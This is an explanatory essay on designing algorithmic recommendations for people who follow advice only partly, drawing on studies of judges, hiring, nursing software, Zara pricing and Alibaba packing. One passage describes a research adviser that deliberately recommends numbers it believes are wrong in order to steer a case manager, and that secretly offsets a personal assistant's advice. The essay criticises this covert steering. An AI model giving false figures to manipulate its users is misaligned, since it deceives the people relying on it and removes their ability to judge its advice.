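Adherence may also depend on the advice itself. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models health apps whose daily recommendations can burden patients and make them less likely to follow later ones. Suppose people would follow a daily recommendation to walk for 40 minutes 20 per cent of the time, and one to walk for 20 minutes 60 per cent of the time. Recommending the longer walk would produce an average of 8 minutes of walking a day, compared with 12 for the shorter one, so in this example adherence matters even for a single decision.

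People may also do something between the advice and their habit. For example, a driver might brake only half as hard as the car recommends. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving every possible action its own probability, which depends on the recommendation and the situation.

### Respecting users or managing them

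Advising B when A is the better treatment is similar to what doctors do when they prescribe a monthly injection to a patient who forgets daily pills. This may seem dishonest, but the doctor can tell the patient why, and the patient can reply that he will set an alarm.

A system that hides its reason prevents that reply. It also misleads users who differ from the average. A doctor whose patients get the right follow-up 90 per cent of the time should choose A, which is worth 90 to her patients, but she could not learn this from a bare recommendation of B. The screen could instead read, "A works better with full follow-up. We suggest B because only 60 per cent of patients here get it." This is true, and it gives her the information she needs to choose A. It also shows the hospital how much benefit patients lose through poor follow-up. If the hospital raised the figure to 80 per cent, A would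 be worth 80 to the average patient, which is more than any change in the advice could achieve.

Some tailoring would stop working if the user knew about it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) study an adviser that shifts its advice to offset what the user already believes. Suppose a system estimates that a patient needs 20 days of rehabilitation, but his case manager thinks he needs 10 and will settle halfway between her figure and the system's. To bring her to 20, the system has to recommend 30, which is more than it estimates he needs. If she found out, she would stop trusting the system's number and the method would fail. Laitinen and Sahlgren's test rules this out, because it holds that an adviser should be able to say openly how she is steering someone.

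Liu and Sinchaisri also allow the adviser's target to be an institution's own objective rather than the truth, so an insurer that wanted the patient home after 6 days could have the system advise 2 days.

Their adviser also adjusts its advice to offset what a user may hear from a personal assistant such as ChatGPT. It can often predict the assistant's advice but not who will ask for it, so the adjustment misleads everyone who never consulted the assistant. In an experiment, 69 people played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. In some rounds, the city's system gave a number that was wrong by the same amount as the personal assistant's, but in the opposite direction. Nobody told the participants. Their average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the system's advice was unadjusted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers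 also calculated the adjustment from the correct answers, which a real adviser would not have. This is weak evidence for giving people false numbers. If the case manager gives the system's estimate too little weight, it would be better to show her how long similar patients needed.

### Recommendations that are costly to reject

Other users follow advice too much, even when they think it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain this by treating a recommendation as a default. The user faces an extra personal penalty if she deviates from it and turns out to be wrong. The penalty may come from an audit, public criticism or a lawsuit, or from the common tendency to feel a loss more strongly when people measure it against a reference point.

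If a judge loses 1 point for detaining a defendant unnecessarily and 4 points for releasing one who then misses court or commits a crime, she should release whenever the risk is at most 1 / (1 + 4) = 20 per cent. If an algorithm recommends detention, and she faces a further 5-point penalty when a release against its advice goes badly, her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10 per cent. She will then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 per cent, although by the court's standards she should release him, and she will not act on what she learned about him in the courtroom.

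The court could try to reduce what a judge personally risks by going against a recommendation. If it can't, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the advice. The algorithm could recommend detention less often, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge could then infer that the risk is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and choose either option without going against a recommendation. She would lose some information, so withholding the recommendation makes most sense in borderline cases, where it would have been least informative.

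A hospital nurse who gets no alert may wrongly assume that the patient is well, much as radiologists may have been reassured when software left a cancer unmarked. When the system has no recommendation, the screen should therefore show that it has none.

### Advice for the cases people find hard

A designer can also concentrate on the decisions that people get wrong without help. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used the applicant's personality type, from A to E. A chart showed all participants how role and personality together determined who was good. All the engineers were good, but only 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications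 applicants were.

The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring every personality type in which at least half of the applicants were good. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire engineers regardless of its advice and follow that advice only when uncertain. The two algorithms' advice differed only for type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring that type, but two of those three were engineers, so the complementary algorithm recommended against it.

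| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations not followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Someone who always followed the complementary algorithm would have been right only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the predictive one. Yet participants made better decisions with the complementary algorithm's advice, even though they deviated from it more often. An employer that chose its software by adherence rate would therefore have picked the less helpful algorithm.

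The researchers told participants how their algorithm turned personality types into recommendations, so this kind of tailoring does not depend on secrecy. Disclosure may even help, since the differences between algorithms were larger among participants who correctly answered questions about how theirs worked. However, these participants may simply have been paying more attention.

The experiment was unusually favourable to this approach because the designers knew exactly what participants could see. A hospital does not know which patients' catheters a nurse will notice. If it left dialysis patients out of the software's calculations because nurses usually notice them, the advice would be more dangerous when nobody did. Complementary advice relies on users deviating in the right cases, so a hospital would have to test whether they do.

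### Passing cases to the person

A system can also leave some cases to people entirely. In learning to defer, developers use data on how well the system and its users perform to train the system to pass on the cases that people handle better. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Software right | Nurses right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with healthy kidneys | 92% | 85% |
| 200 with kidney disease | 60% | 90% |

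The software alone would make 856 correct decisions and the nurses alone 860. If the software handled the 800 and passed the 200 to nurses, together they would make 736 + 180 = 916 correct decisions. This assumes that someone carries out the software's decisions on the 800. If nurses may override those too, the total could rise or fall.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested a "triage" algorithm of this kind, which made no recommendation for two of the five personality types. Participants who used it were right 78.8 per cent of the time, more often than with the predictive algorithm. Combining triage with complementary advice should have worked best, since a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake with it. Real participants were right 80.1 per cent of the time, about the same as with the simpler complementary algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect people do worse when the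 rule behind the advice is too complicated.

One proposal for designers who have no data on how users respond to advice is to learn from users' past mistakes. Suppose a hospital wants software to advise nurses on whom to treat, and treating a patient unnecessarily is as bad as failing to treat one who needs it. The hospital takes patient records from before it had the software and groups similar patients together. If more than half of the patients nurses left untreated in a group would have benefited from treatment, the software recommends treatment for that group. If more than half of the patients nurses treated would have been better off without it, the software recommends against treatment. Otherwise it makes no recommendation.

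This rule allows nurses to ignore some of the advice, but it requires that they be at least as likely to follow it when they would otherwise have made a mistake as when they would have been right. A hospital can recommend more often if it expects nurses to be good at telling these cases apart, and should recommend less often if it fears the opposite.

Deferral depends on the software recognising the cases it is bad at. The man in the sepsis case has no record of dialysis, so the software would put him among the 800 with healthy kidneys. It would not pass him to his nurse, so she needs to be able to override it. Deferral could also change how well nurses decide, because they might give more time to the cases they receive but would get less practice with ordinary ones.

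### Deviation in shops and warehouses

The reason users deviate from advice should determine whether a company changes the advice or its presentation. The fashion retailer Zara uses software to recommend clearance prices but deliberately lets managers set different ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that the software raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 trial, but managers often ignored its recommendations after Zara introduced it widely in 2010.

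The managers had long set prices by how quickly stock was running out, and they kept doing so. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that a product's stock would last was associated with a 2.3 per cent increase in the probability of deviating. The software maximised revenue, which was also the managers' official goal, but the stock figures were more prominent. Managers of Zara's own stores also deviated more when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers, if anything, deviated less and left the extra work to the software.

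Zara kept the same pricing algorithm but changed the information it showed managers. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. After both changes, adherence at franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that revenue also rose. This approach respects managers more than shifting the recommended price to counter their habits, because it gives them a reason they can examine and reject.

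Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed the advice its software gives warehouse workers about which box to use for each order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers deviated from the original advice on 5.8 per cent of packages, and that this made packing slower. Some workers had information the algorithm lacked, for example that a coat can be folded into a smaller box. Others took a larger box to avoid a complicated packing job.

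Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the recommended size in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. They report that, among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

Building expected deviations into the instructions is easy to defend here because the worst result is probably some wasted cardboard, and workers can still choose another box. It would be harder to defend in a hospital that removed a tedious safety check from its recommendations because nurses were skipping it.

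### Learning from override records

Alibaba's override records were useful because they showed what data the algorithm lacked. If workers keep fitting coats into smaller boxes, the company can add data on which items fold. A hospital can learn from twenty overrides marked "on dialysis" that its software needs kidney data. But override records can also mislead the people improving a system.

A hospital could easily overestimate adherence. Suppose its software recommends fluids 1,000 times, and in 800 of those cases nurses would have given fluids anyway. In the other 200, they follow the advice 60 times. In total, 860 decisions, or 86 per cent, match the advice, but nurses followed it in only 30 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have done something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when advice and habit agree, nobody can tell whether the user was following the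 advice. A designer who took θ to be 0.86 would recommend treatment A in the earlier example, when B would be far better.

As with bail decisions, records show only the outcome of the action taken, so a doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy may never learn whether the patient had cancer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which even a rational user can overrule a machine indefinitely because she checks its accuracy only when she acts. Similarly, a developer that trains the next version only on patients who had biopsies learns nothing about the patients whom doctors sent home, who may differ from those tested.

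Software trained to treat users' decisions as the right answers can learn the users' mistakes. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and nurses override 20 of its recommendations, of which 5 were wrong and 15 were right. The nurses' final decisions are right in 90 + 5 − 15 = 80 cases. If the developer retrains the software to agree with the nurses in every case, it will be right in only 80 cases, but it will look greatly improved because the override rate will have fallen from 20 per cent to zero.

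Overrides are therefore better treated as cases to investigate than as correct answers. The hospital could have an independent doctor review a sample of them, along with a sample of recommendations that nurses accepted, since wrong advice that everyone follows never appears among the overrides.

Staff may also fear that managers will use the records against them. The paper on imperfect compliance protects its records with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system learns. This makes it hard to infer one person's behaviour from the finished system, but it would not stop a manager from opening the original log, so the hospital would have to restrict access to the log.

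Randomised recommendations give the most reliable evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest randomly assigning each case to one of several sets of recommendations and comparing the results for all cases in each group, whether or not users followed the advice. This measures the effect of giving the advice, including the effect of users' deviations from it. The comparison assumes that people will respond the same way once a hospital adopts one version for everyone, which may not hold if nurses pay more attention to a rare alert than to a frequent one.

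A hospital could ethically withhold alerts at random for borderline patients if doctors do not know whether an alert helps these patients, but not for a patient who clearly needs treatment. McLaughlin and Spiess expect withholding alerts to be most useful for borderline patients, so the trial would also test that idea.
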